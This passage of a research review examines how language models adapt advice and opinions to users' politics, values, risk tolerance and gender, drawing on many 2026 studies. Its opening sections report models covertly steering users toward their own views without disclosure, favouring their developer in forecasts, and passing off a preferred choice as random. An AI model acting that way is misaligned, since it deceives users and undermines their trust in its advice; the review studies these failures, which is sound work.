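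Models criticized the user's position much more often when they had picked the opposing side. In the hypothetical framing, replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's view 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model and 16% of the time when the user agreed. They gave one-sided praise to the opposing view 36% of the time when the user disagreed and 4% of the time when the user agreed.

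Few of these replies told the user that the model had a view. Among replies critical of the user's position, 85% did not. Sonnet disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, while no other model did so in more than 9%. Disclosure rose from 8% of all replies to 15% in the advice framing.

Sonnet's advice about code repositories shows how users could fail to notice that a model's advice favors its own view. Sonnet preferred a single repository, and it told both users that it would pressure-test their view. It then described the weaknesses of several repositories for small teams to the user who preferred them, and the strengths of a single repository to the user who preferred that. The judges scored the replies +2.5 and +2.0, both toward Sonnet's preference. Although only one user faced much opposition, both would probably think that Sonnet had tested their view fairly.

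The 85% also includes much blunter replies, such as Grok answering "No" to someone who wants student debt cancelled. The user will almost certainly notice the disagreement, but the reply still counts as undisclosed because Grok presents "No" as the answer to the question, not as its own opinion. Pradhan and colleagues call the whole pattern covert steering, a term that fits Sonnet's repository advice better than Grok's reply.

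*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found similar non-disclosure on questions where the model's preferences should not have mattered. In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their own developer, than when it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimate. GPT models did not show this bias.

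In another test, a user asked the model to break a tie by choosing randomly between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activity that the models themselves had said they preferred, and mostly presented the choice as random. Many of the effects were small, and Betley and colleagues had to infer some of the models' values from their behaviour. But the tasks differed greatly from those of Pradhan and colleagues, so the lack of disclosure is less likely to come from one particular prompt.

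### Reading the model's position from its activations

When Ministral backs whatever policy the user favours, its own position might have disappeared, or it might still be present inside the model without affecting the reply. Pradhan and colleagues looked for it with a linear probe, a classifier that makes a yes-or-no prediction from the sum of a model's activations, each multiplied by a learned weight. The probe predicted whether the side named in the prompt was the one the model had picked in the forced choice.

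On policy questions, the probe correctly predicted Ministral's own pick 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. The researchers always tested it on questions left out of its training. A probe trained on one framing worked on the others, and a probe trained on four of the five subject areas worked on the fifth. So Ministral's activations contained information about its own pick even when its reply followed the user.

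This doesn't show that the model used the information, or exactly what the probe detected. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly respond to something broader, such as how much a position resembles what an AI assistant usually says.

They therefore tried changing the signal. For each open-weight model, they computed the difference between its average activations when it agreed with the side in the prompt and when it disagreed. They then used activation steering to push the model away from its own side, with a strength of three times that difference. Qwen's replies to hypotheticals moved from +1.29 to −1.76, so they favoured the side it had not picked. Ministral's replies flipped too, but Muse's barely moved. A push of half the strength had a smaller effect, and an equally strong push in a random direction had almost none.

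In a more selective test on the moral questions, the researchers applied the push only when the user disagreed with the model. Qwen's and Ministral's replies then moved toward the user's side. The same push hardly affected the arguments that models wrote on request. The largest change was in Qwen's arguments, where the score for how much they reflected its own pick rose from 0.03 to 0.50 on a scale up to 4.

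Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models register agreement or disagreement in every framing, and that training determines which kinds of request let this signal affect the reply. The results fit this explanation, but one control test leaves some doubt. Replies changed when the researchers reversed the signal but not when they deleted it. If the advice normally depended on the signal, deleting it should have weakened the influence of the model's own view. The researchers suggest that the model may store the same information in several places. But the reversal was three times the signal's natural size, so it could also have changed replies by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

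The full-strength push also garbled about half of Ministral's replies, and the researchers excluded those. The half-strength push left 96% of Ministral's replies usable and moved them in the same direction, so the half-strength result is better evidence for that model.

The researchers also tested a possible remedy, which was to apply the push only when the probe flagged a disagreement between the model and the user. The probe flagged 77% of the cases in which Ministral disagreed with the user, but also 26% of those in which it agreed. For Muse, the figures were 51% and 34%. Even a perfect probe would only make the model agree with its user more, which would not necessarily improve its advice.

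These experiments on activations covered only the three open-weight models, so they can't explain why Grok and Sonnet behave so differently. The behavioural results are also limited because each framing used a single English template, the conversations ended after one reply, and the user always leaned one way. AI judges produced all the scores. The two judges agreed closely (a correlation of 0.98), but nobody has checked their scores against human ratings.

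### When the user's politics emerge in conversation

Real users seldom state their political views in one sentence. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user gradually revealed a political view, asked a direct question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for an answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

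| System | Abstentions on abortion | Average answer to strongly liberal users | Average answer to strongly conservative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 8.40 | 4.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.21 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 8.35 | 6.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 4.05 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | none |

The sixth system, Claude Opus 4.8, abstained 92% of the time. It took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in at most 5% of its answers to any other group. Some of its answers to the conservative users favoured legal abortion and others opposed it, so these users did not reliably get an answer they would agree with.

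All six systems moved toward the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can follow a user, and they hold back on abortion because of the topic. On climate change, four of the systems gave sceptics and non-sceptics nearly identical answers, while Grok played down the problem for sceptics.

A model can also decline to take a position after its earlier replies have already varied with the user's politics. DeepSeek usually abstained when the user finally asked about abortion, but its replies to the user's last remark before that question averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Researchers who scored only the answer to the final question would mostly have recorded neutrality.

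Grok 4.3 abstained in 85% of its answers on abortion, which is hard to reconcile with Pradhan and colleagues' finding that Grok 4.6 failed to reach a verdict in only 3% of its policy replies. The two results differ in topic, prompt and model version, and the version alone can matter a good deal. In Timoneda's saved conversations with Grok 3, the model seldom took a position until the user pressed a second time, and then it answered 56% of strongly liberal users. Its answers to these users averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the user had pressed.

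The users in these conversations asked what the system thought, not which policy to support, so its answers are stated opinions. But someone who has just spent seven messages explaining their own view may well take them as advice.

### Labels, opinions and choice of words

Models respond differently to a user's political label than to the user's stated opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately and together in 13 models. Each model wrote a short commentary on a news item about a policy dispute. Some prompts gave only the user's political type, one of nine American types such as "Committed Conservatives". Others gave only a first-person opinion, and others gave both. AI judges scored the commentary from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

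With labels only, commentaries for right-wing and left-wing users differed by 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. With opinions only, Llama's commentaries differed by 10.3 points, while Kimi's moved 5.2 points away from the user's opinion. Across the 13 models, those that responded more to labels tended to respond less to opinions (rank correlation −0.76).

For a few models, a political label can even outweigh the opinion stated with it. When a user described as a Committed Conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, the commentaries from Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B shifted to the right by almost 7 points. The judges agreed less when a prompt contained both a label and an opinion, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain. Still, a conservative who supports stricter environmental rules, and who adds the label to their profile to help the model understand them, could get a more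 conservative commentary than if they had left it out.

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models role personas. The persona accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in where the commentary fell on the scale, but no more than 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's label or opinion moved it. So a conservative persona changes the model's initial position, but a left-wing user still moves it about as far. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, right-wing and left-wing personas had nearly the same effect on ready-made replies to everyday requests. A political persona probably has more opportunity to show in commentary on political news.

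The model was instructed to give an opinion on the news item and stick to analysis and commentary, so none of these commentaries had to recommend a policy. The prompt also described the analysis as being for a user with the given background, which invites the model to tailor it. A ten-point gap could come from different conclusions, or from the same facts arranged to favour different sides.

Users can also signal their politics without meaning to. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of the pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Stating that the user was liberal or conservative also shifted answers toward the user's side, and had a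 much larger effect than stating the user's race, gender, age or education. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) likewise found a large shift when the person asking was a conservative Republican. Both studies measured stated positions, so they show that models react to political cues, but not whether models would advise people to back different policies.

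### Do the proposed policies change?

The closest evidence on policy recommendations comes from a small study of ChatGPT, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025). The researchers wrote two user profiles, each with four short statements on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One profile was typical of Republican voters and the other of Democratic voters, though neither named a party. The researchers entered the statements either as custom instructions, which apply to every conversation, or through ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from earlier chats. They then asked ChatGPT eight questions on other subjects.

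| Question and method | Republican-style profile | Democratic-style profile | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to improve America, custom instructions | Finish border barriers, support local school choice, set term limits for Congress | Reduce gaps in school funding, register voters automatically, invest in clean energy | The policies |
| How to improve America, memory | Teach civics and national history, support local businesses | Make college affordable, expand diversity programmes | Some policies, with shared themes of education, unity and the economy |
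| Should voter registration be necessary, custom instructions | Yes, with more stress on security | Yes, with more stress on access | Mostly the reasons |
| Should voter registration be necessary, memory | Yes, to prevent fraud and keep order | Yes, for the same reasons, with a brief mention of current problems | Very little |

With custom instructions, ChatGPT proposed clearly different policies for improving the country. The proposals covered borders, schools and clean energy, which neither profile had mentioned, so ChatGPT apparently inferred a wider political outlook from the four statements. This will suit users whose opinions all match one party's, but a user who opposes abortion and wants more immigration would get proposals they disagree with.

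The answers on voter registration suggest that the difference is partly in which ideas ChatGPT mentioned. When the researchers asked about registration directly, ChatGPT listed automatic registration as an option for both custom-instruction profiles. When they asked how to improve America, it suggested automatic registration only to the Democratic-style profile. A profile can affect which ideas appear in response to an open request for three, even if the model would give both users the same answer about each idea.

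Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured the share of all distinct words in a pair of replies that appeared in both. For the two custom-instruction profiles, this overlap was 0.18 on improving America, where the policies differed, and 0.24 on voter registration, where the verdict was the same. Word overlap therefore barely distinguishes a new recommendation from the old one with new reasons, so someone has to read the replies to tell which it is.

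The results call for caution because the researchers asked each question only once per condition, apart from two about recent events, and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. When they asked for news stories on two different days, ChatGPT mostly chose different stories even for the same profile. Some of the policy differences could also be chance, although border barriers and school choice fit the Republican-style profile too closely to be entirely random.

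The comparison between the two methods is weaker still because the Democratic-style and Republican-style memories were created differently. ChatGPT saved the Democratic-style views after some conversation. It gave arguments against the Republican-style views on diversity programmes and vaccination, and saved them only when the researchers directly told it to remember them, after 20 messages about diversity programmes and 10 about vaccination. The stored profiles may therefore have differed in detail as well as in politics.

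Environmental advice would be a good subject for a larger test, because researchers can convert a recommendation about cars, heating or food into tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) did this for 31 models without personas. A person who followed a model's recommendations would save from under one tonne to about five tonnes a year, depending on the model.

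Separately, they gave Grok 4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identities such as chief financial officer or employee of an environmental group, and measured the models' environmental attitudes with a questionnaire. They tried each identity both as a role persona and as a user profile. The table shows how far the answers moved on average, combining two attitude scales that each run from 0 to 10.

| Model | Role persona ("You are") | User profile ("I am") |
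|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

Models with greener views on one of these scales also tended to recommend larger carbon savings, though there were exceptions. DeepSeek-Chat, for example, scored high on the attitude scale but recommended comparatively small savings. The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that lowering one model's attitude score would make its recommendations less ambitious. A financial officer's profile usually lowered the attitude scores, but Kunkel and colleagues report no carbon figures for models with personas or user profiles, so it is unclear whether the profile also changed the recommendations.

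## Can personal advice be fitted to a user's values?

As with policy questions, researchers have no formula for checking personal advice, but they can test whether it reflects the priorities of the person who asked. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran this test using values that real people had reported, and compared several ways of steering a model toward those values.

### Scenarios and profiles

The test needed questions that people with different values would answer differently. Language models wrote first-person stories in which two Schwartz values from different regions of the circle conflict. Each story ends with a broad request for advice. In one, the organizer of a seaside town's summer festival has to decide whether to allow a wingfoil show beside a recovering seagrass bed. Other models checked the stories and removed the lopsided ones, which left 1,501 stories covering 132 pairs of values.

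The profiles came from 959 American adults who had filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 values, to be as different from one another as possible. This is a good test of whether a method works for unusual people, but it means the averages below don't describe typical Americans, many of whom have similar profiles.

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. For each profile, it answered 132 scenarios that had not been used in training, for a total of 20,064 replies per steering method. Every prompt included an instruction to recommend one side clearly, so abstaining was not an option.

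### From a profile to a score

Tradition is added as a fourth relevant value for the invented woman choosing between Singapore and her father. Multiplying each value's relevance by her own score for it gives the following targets and lower priorities.

| Value | Relevance | Her score | Product | Place in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | Target |
| Stimulation | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 | Target |
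| Caring | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Lower priority |
| Tradition | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.45 | Lower priority |

Once the model has replied, another model, GPT-4o-mini, rates from 1 to 6 how strongly the reply reflects each value. The researchers then compare the order of these ratings with the order of the user's own scores, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of relevant values and *d* is the difference between a value's rank in the profile and its rank in the reply. The result ranges from 1, when the two rankings match, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The next table applies the formula to three invented replies.

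| Reply | Achievement | Stimulation | Caring | Tradition | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the post. It is the biggest step your career will offer. | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Turn it down. Your father needs you. | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | −0.6 |
| Turn it down. You will rise faster at head office, and can still help your father. | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |

In the first reply, stimulation and caring are each one rank out of place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The third reply recommends the opposite and still scores 0.4, because its argument is based on the value she ranks first.

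### How well the methods worked

The table gives each method's average rank correlation and GPT-4o's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the reasoning in Llama's replies supported the recommendation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, another small open-weight model, and tried the prompting methods on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Logical quality (Llama) |
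|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 0.543 | not tested | 3.16 |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.522 | 0.593 | not tested | 3.41 |

The user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost no difference to how well the advice matched their values. Either these facts are weak predictors of how a person ranks achievement against care, or the models could not infer the ranking from them. Personalizing advice from demographics alone would therefore probably not bring it closer to a user's values.

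Gemini's correlations were lower than Llama's throughout, but selecting values raised them slightly more (by 0.29, compared with 0.24 for Llama). On Qwen, adding activation steering to the prompt barely helped and lowered the logic score from 3.49 to 2.74, although the researchers had put less work into tuning it for that model. On Llama, fine-tuning without the prompt did about as well as the prompt alone (0.377 and 0.372). So a user who can only write a prompt isn't at a great disadvantage, as long as the prompt contains the right values.

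Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit the advantage over the full profile to selecting the values that matter for the question and contrasting them with lower priorities. Most of the advantage seems to come from the contrast. When they deleted the lower-priority values from the prompt and kept the two target values, the correlation on Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295, practically the same as the full profile's 0.292, though this check used half as many replies. A prompt that says only that the invented user values achievement and stimulation doesn't specify what she would give up for them, so the model can still give her father's needs heavy weight.

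The logic scores fell as the steering got stronger, but human readers' ratings fell less. Fifty-two people gave the ordinary replies an average of 4.10, those with selected values 4.04, and those with selected values and fine-tuning 3.88. The judge had scored the fine-tuned replies at 3.41. It also gave lower scores to replies that served self-interested values, even when only the prompt had changed, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that it partly marked down the values themselves. The readers agreed only weakly with one another, though, so it remains unclear how much the steering lowers quality.

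### What readers noticed

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also had 51 people rate how strongly replies expressed particular values, on the same 1-to-6 scale. Each person read five ordinary replies and five written with selected values. Average ratings for the targeted values rose from 4.44 to 4.62, a gain of 0.19 before rounding, while ratings for the other values barely changed. The prompt had the intended effect, but the gain was small, equivalent to about one rating in five rising by a single point.

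The same method nearly tripled the rank correlation on Llama. The two results are compatible because a rank correlation depends only on order. If a reply expresses achievement and caring to about the same degree, a small change in emphasis can swap their ranks and raise the correlation sharply, while a reader might hardly notice.

The ordinary replies also left limited room for improvement. Replies to a story about a career move tend to mention achievement, whatever the user values. An average can also hide variation between people. The ordinary advice may already have suited many users, and fitting it to their values may have changed it a good deal for only a few.

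The readers rated only the prompting method, which was the weakest of the three that used selected values. Activation steering and fine-tuning may produce differences that people notice more easily. But the evidence that fine-tuning expresses a user's values best comes entirely from the automatic rater, whose ratings correlated at 0.48 with the readers' on the replies both rated. Language models also wrote and labelled the training examples, so the fine-tuned model may have learned phrasing that another language model readily classifies as achievement or care.

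### Why power and achievement are harder to serve

The advice fitted users who put power or achievement first less well than it fitted users who put care for others first. The table compares four groups of users, grouped by their highest value, on the two models used as a check. Dominance means power over people, and universal concern means concern for equality and justice for everyone.

| User's highest value | Qwen3-8B: no personalization → selected values | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: no personalization → selected values |
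|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −0.04 → 0.45 | −0.08 → 0.26 |
| Achievement | 0.08 → 0.42 | 0.13 → 0.32 |
| Caring | 0.16 → 0.55 | 0.07 → 0.35 |
| Universal concern | 0.17 → 0.61 | 0.15 → 0.42 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture, but did not test, that training makes models helpful to others and cautious by default, so values that fit these tendencies are easier for models to express. This would explain the results for dominance quite well. Ordinary advice ran slightly against the priorities of users who value dominance. Selecting their values improved the match by more than it did for users who value caring, but the match started so much lower that it still ended up lower.

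Achievement is harder to explain this way. On Gemini, ordinary advice already suited achievement-first users better than caring-first ones, yet the achievement-first users gained the least from steering of all 19 groups, and the same was true on Qwen. Perhaps models treat achievement as a reason for almost any option, so asking for more of it changes little. Comparing a model before and after assistant training would test this fairly directly.

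### The same value can support either option

The automatic rater's score depends partly on which option the model recommends, so changing that option will often change the score, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the option changed.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, wrote replies that deliberately separate the recommendation from the value used to justify it. In their example, a parent is choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. One reply recommends the family time because being present is how a parent cares for children. Another recommends the promotion because the extra money will care for them in the long run. Both replies appeal to care for the family, but they recommend opposite choices. Before using such replies, the researchers checked that readers could identify both the recommendation and the value at least 85%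 of the time.

They then showed 121 people eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The researchers used each person's values questionnaire to work out which option and which reasons would suit them. One adviser matched both, one matched only the option and one matched only the reasons. When choosing whom to ask for advice, people most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the other option (40% of choices), about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched both.

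If people care this much about reasons, a measure of expressed values captures something that matters to them. But the preference was modest, since picking at random would give each adviser a third of the choices. The questionnaire alone also determined which option was "wrong", so a participant who valued achievement but still wanted to go to a friend's birthday party would have counted as choosing an adviser that disagreed with them.

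The preference also weakened when people imagined using the advisers for new tasks. The gap between the fully matched adviser and the one that matched only the reasons shifted by 12.9 points towards the fully matched one. People chose no adviser 38% of the time when the task was to act on their behalf, compared with 12% when it was only to advise. An adviser's reasons may be enough for people who make the final decision themselves, but those who delegate it have to live with the option the adviser chooses.

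Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe one case in which the recommended option did change. The user has won a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but helps three older neighbours with medication and transport, and takes the late feeding shift for a sister's newborn twins. The user's highest values include achievement and self-direction. Llama recommended staying home when its advice was not personalized or was personalized only with demographics, but it favoured the residency with every method that used the user's values.

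This case was chosen as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often the same thing happens. Every prompt required a clear recommendation and each scenario has two defined sides, so it may be possible to find out by counting how often the replies advised people with opposite priorities to do different things.

### Moral dilemmas with two options

Other researchers have counted how often models change their choices in moral dilemmas, usually when given one value rather than a whole profile. In *Right vs. Right* (2024), models chose between two actions, then faced the same dilemma again and were told to favour the value they had chosen against. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched in 83.1% of the dilemmas and GPT-4o in 71.0%. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, switched most often, at 85.4%. These three models had the highest switch rates in the test, and all are now old, but the result shows that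 a plain instruction can overturn a model's choice in most cases.

A user's preference had a weaker effect in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, by Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026). They gave 358 everyday dilemmas to five families of models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one, an injured footballer must decide whether to play in a decisive match. They added a short cue toward one of the two values at stake, such as a remark that the user would prefer the option that prioritizes courage. They tried seven kinds of cue, including a survey result, an emotional appeal and a role persona ("You are a fair assistant").

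When a model had originally chosen against the value in the cue, it reversed its choice 24.7% of the time when given the cue. When it had already chosen in line with the cue, it switched away only 3.8% of the time. Some switching would happen by chance in either direction, so the 3.8% is a rough estimate of that noise, and most of the 24.7% is probably a real effect. The reversal rate ranged from 15.5% for integrity to 35.8% for patience.

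Statements of the user's preference and emotional appeals were the strongest cues, and role personas were among the weaker ones. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of steering on the same dilemmas, and it suggests that telling the model about the user has more effect than giving it a persona. However, the persona prompt was only a few words long, and a fuller description might have had a larger effect.

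The gap between roughly 25% and more than 70% probably has several causes. The two studies used different models and dilemmas, and the lower figure averages strong cues with weak ones. The wording probably matters too, since "Favour courage" is an instruction, while "I would prefer courage" gives the model one consideration among several. A model that resists a stated preference may be giving independent advice, which some users will want, or it may be following its own moral position, as the models in Pradhan and colleagues' study often did.

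### Money

Financial advice provides the clearest evidence that current models change their recommendations when a user's preferences change, because the recommendation is a number. The question also matters in practice because in June 2026 ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" to personalize its answers (*Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026).

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used data on 800 American households that had answered the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. The four possible answers ran from taking substantial risks to taking none. Seven models recommended what share of its financial assets each household should put in stocks, once given its 2007 answer and once given its 2009 answer. The two prompts were otherwise identical and included the household's age, education, income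 and wealth as of 2007.

| Model | Average change when the same prompt ran twice | Average change when the risk answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 35.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 34.3 |

One answer would therefore lead a model to advise a household with $100,000 to move about $24,000 to $35,000 into or out of stocks. Willingness to take risks isn't one of the Schwartz values, but it is a personal preference that ought to affect this kind of advice. Models can fit a recommendation to a preference when the user states it explicitly and it bears directly on the question.

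Language models may rely too much on a client's stated risk tolerance when they recommend investments. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and worked out which facts best predicted the recommended investments. Stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income mattered very little. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, spread the weight more evenly. In a test by Bakshi and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of the 100 clients who rated their willingness to take risks at 0 out of 10, whatever their age or wealth. This resembles the voting advice in which chatbots seemed to use a long list of opinions mainly to sort voters into left and right. The advice differs between users, but much of what they say about themselves has little effect on it.

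Heavy reliance on one answer also makes errors in the profile more harmful. In the full survey panel, 41% of people gave a different answer two years later. Some probably changed their minds after the 2008 financial crisis, but in another group, retested after six months without a crisis, about a third changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made their advice to cautious clients too generic. They told people unwilling to take any risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking the client one clarifying question worked much better in a scripted test. When the client then corrected the answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9.

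A Schwartz profile should be somewhat more stable than the answer to a single risk question, because the long questionnaire averages three items per value. But the selection method uses only the two highest products, so a small change in a user's answers could replace one target with another.

### Careers and identity

Career advice can also vary with the user's gender, even when the user has said nothing about values. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked models how candidates should negotiate a job offer and varied the candidate's gender. In 6,000 open-ended requests, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher on average when the candidate was a man. In another 80,000 requests, which revealed gender only through first names and pronouns, four models recommended a target salary. All four recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6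 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594.

Models also gave remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher priority for women, and stock options, relocation help and severance pay higher priority for men. These differences closely followed 500 American adults' ratings of how strongly each term is associated with a traditional breadwinner or a caregiver.

This need not conflict with Poole and Jahanbakhsh's finding that demographics barely affected how well advice matched a user's values, because advice can change without getting closer to what the person wants. Some women put flexibility first, but the models could not know whether this candidate was one of them. If the invented user asked how to negotiate the terms of the Singapore post, she might hear more about flexible hours than a man would, even though she ranks achievement first.

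Users may also reveal their identity through how they write. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) used questions that people had written themselves and simulated the results of following the model's advice. Average wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with men's prompts than with women's. The researchers then added labels such as "I am a man" at random to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. They concluded that the gap arose partly because men and women ask differently and partly because the model answers the same question differently when the stated gender changes.

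How a model learns about the user greatly affects how much its answers differ between groups. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older models on questions such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and who was at fault in a quarrel. It compared users by gender, age and ethnicity across eight kinds of task, which gave 24 comparisons. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 comparisons when users stated the attribute in their message, in nine when the model could only infer it from earlier conversations with real people, and in one when the model saw only a name in its background instructions.

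An experiment that opens every question with "I am a woman" will therefore tend to exaggerate how much advice changes in ordinary use, where people seldom mention such things. The same may be true of experiments on values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave the model a list of priorities from a questionnaire, and a chatbot that had to infer them from past conversations might adapt its advice much less.

### Relationships and family

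The closest evidence on relationship advice concerns role personas based on language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) took 600 questions about colleagues, friends, partners and relatives from a public advice forum. Eight models answered them both in English, while playing a native speaker of another language, and in that language itself. The models also had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a gentler route such as mediation or compromise.

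Models chose confrontation more often, and the gentler route less often, when they played a persona than when they worked in another language. One user complained that her boyfriend always answered criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5 chose confrontation when it played a Korean speaker and the gentler route when it worked in Korean. So a persona can be associated with a different course of action as well as a different tone. But this comparison doesn't show how using a persona or another language would change ordinary English advice, and nobody in the experiment had stated any values.

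*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested dilemmas closer to the invented user's family conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised people from ten countries on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and an eldest child's wish to move abroad. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" shifted all three models' advice toward the group. But across the whole test, their advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries would suggest. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice put the group first more than the survey answers did.

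These scores don't measure how many users got a different recommendation, and the benchmark is rough. For example, it compares advice on an arranged marriage with a country's average attitude to divorce. A national average is also a poor target for personal advice. An Indian woman who asks a chatbot how to get out of an arranged marriage has already shown something about her own values, and advice closer to the Indian average could serve her worse.

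## Why can advice stay generic when stated opinions shift?

Models can change their advice a great deal because of one fact about the user, as they did when a household changed its answer about financial risk. Yet the Dutch chatbots put the same two parties first for most voters, even when given long lists of opinions. There are six possible explanations for why advice stays generic while stated opinions shift, and several could be true at once. An invented model of how an adviser chooses makes them easier to compare, but it is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that chatbots work this way.

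### A shift too small to change the recommendation

Suppose an adviser gives every option a score and recommends the option with the highest one:

score = default appeal + steering strength × fit with the user's values

Suppose that, for the invented woman choosing between Singapore and her father, staying has a default appeal of 6 and going has 4. Staying then leads by 2 points when the adviser knows nothing about the user. This woman ranks achievement first, so going has a fit of 1 and staying has a fit of 0.

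| Steering strength | Score for going | Score for staying | Recommendation | Share of "go" if replies vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Stay | 12% |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | Stay | 38% |
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | Go | 62% |

At a strength of 1.5, her values have closed three quarters of the gap. The reply might now praise the post at length and suggest asking whether it will still be open next year, but it still tells her to stay. A questionnaire would probably register this change because an answer on a scale can move by one step, while a recommendation changes only when one option overtakes the other.

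The last column shows the share of "go" replies if the adviser sometimes picks the lower-scoring option. It uses a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the score for going minus the score for staying. The share of "go" replies triples between the first two rows, although most replies are still "stay". A researcher who asked once with her values and once without them would probably get "stay" both times and miss the change.

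Some real results fit this pattern. When Pradhan and colleagues pushed open-weight models away from their own side, a half-strength push left the replies close to neutral on average, and only the full push reversed them in Qwen and Ministral. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a smaller case in Claude Haiku 3.5. Under a preschool-student persona, the model answered that it didn't know the square root of 27, which it otherwise got right, but it could still give the square root of 25. The researchers traced the "I don't know" partly to an internal signal for playing a child and partly to one for hard problems. The hard-problem signal was also active under a graduate-student persona, which answered correctly, so that signal alone wasn't enough to produce the "I don't know". This is one informal example about arithmetic, but it shows that a persona can change one answer without changing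 a very similar one.

Each of the six explanations corresponds to a different part of the illustration and predicts that a different change would make the advice vary between users.

| Explanation | In the illustration | What should make the advice differ |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't notice which values are at stake | Steering strength is near zero | Naming those values in the request |
| A long profile buries the relevant values | Steering strength is low | Removing the irrelevant values |
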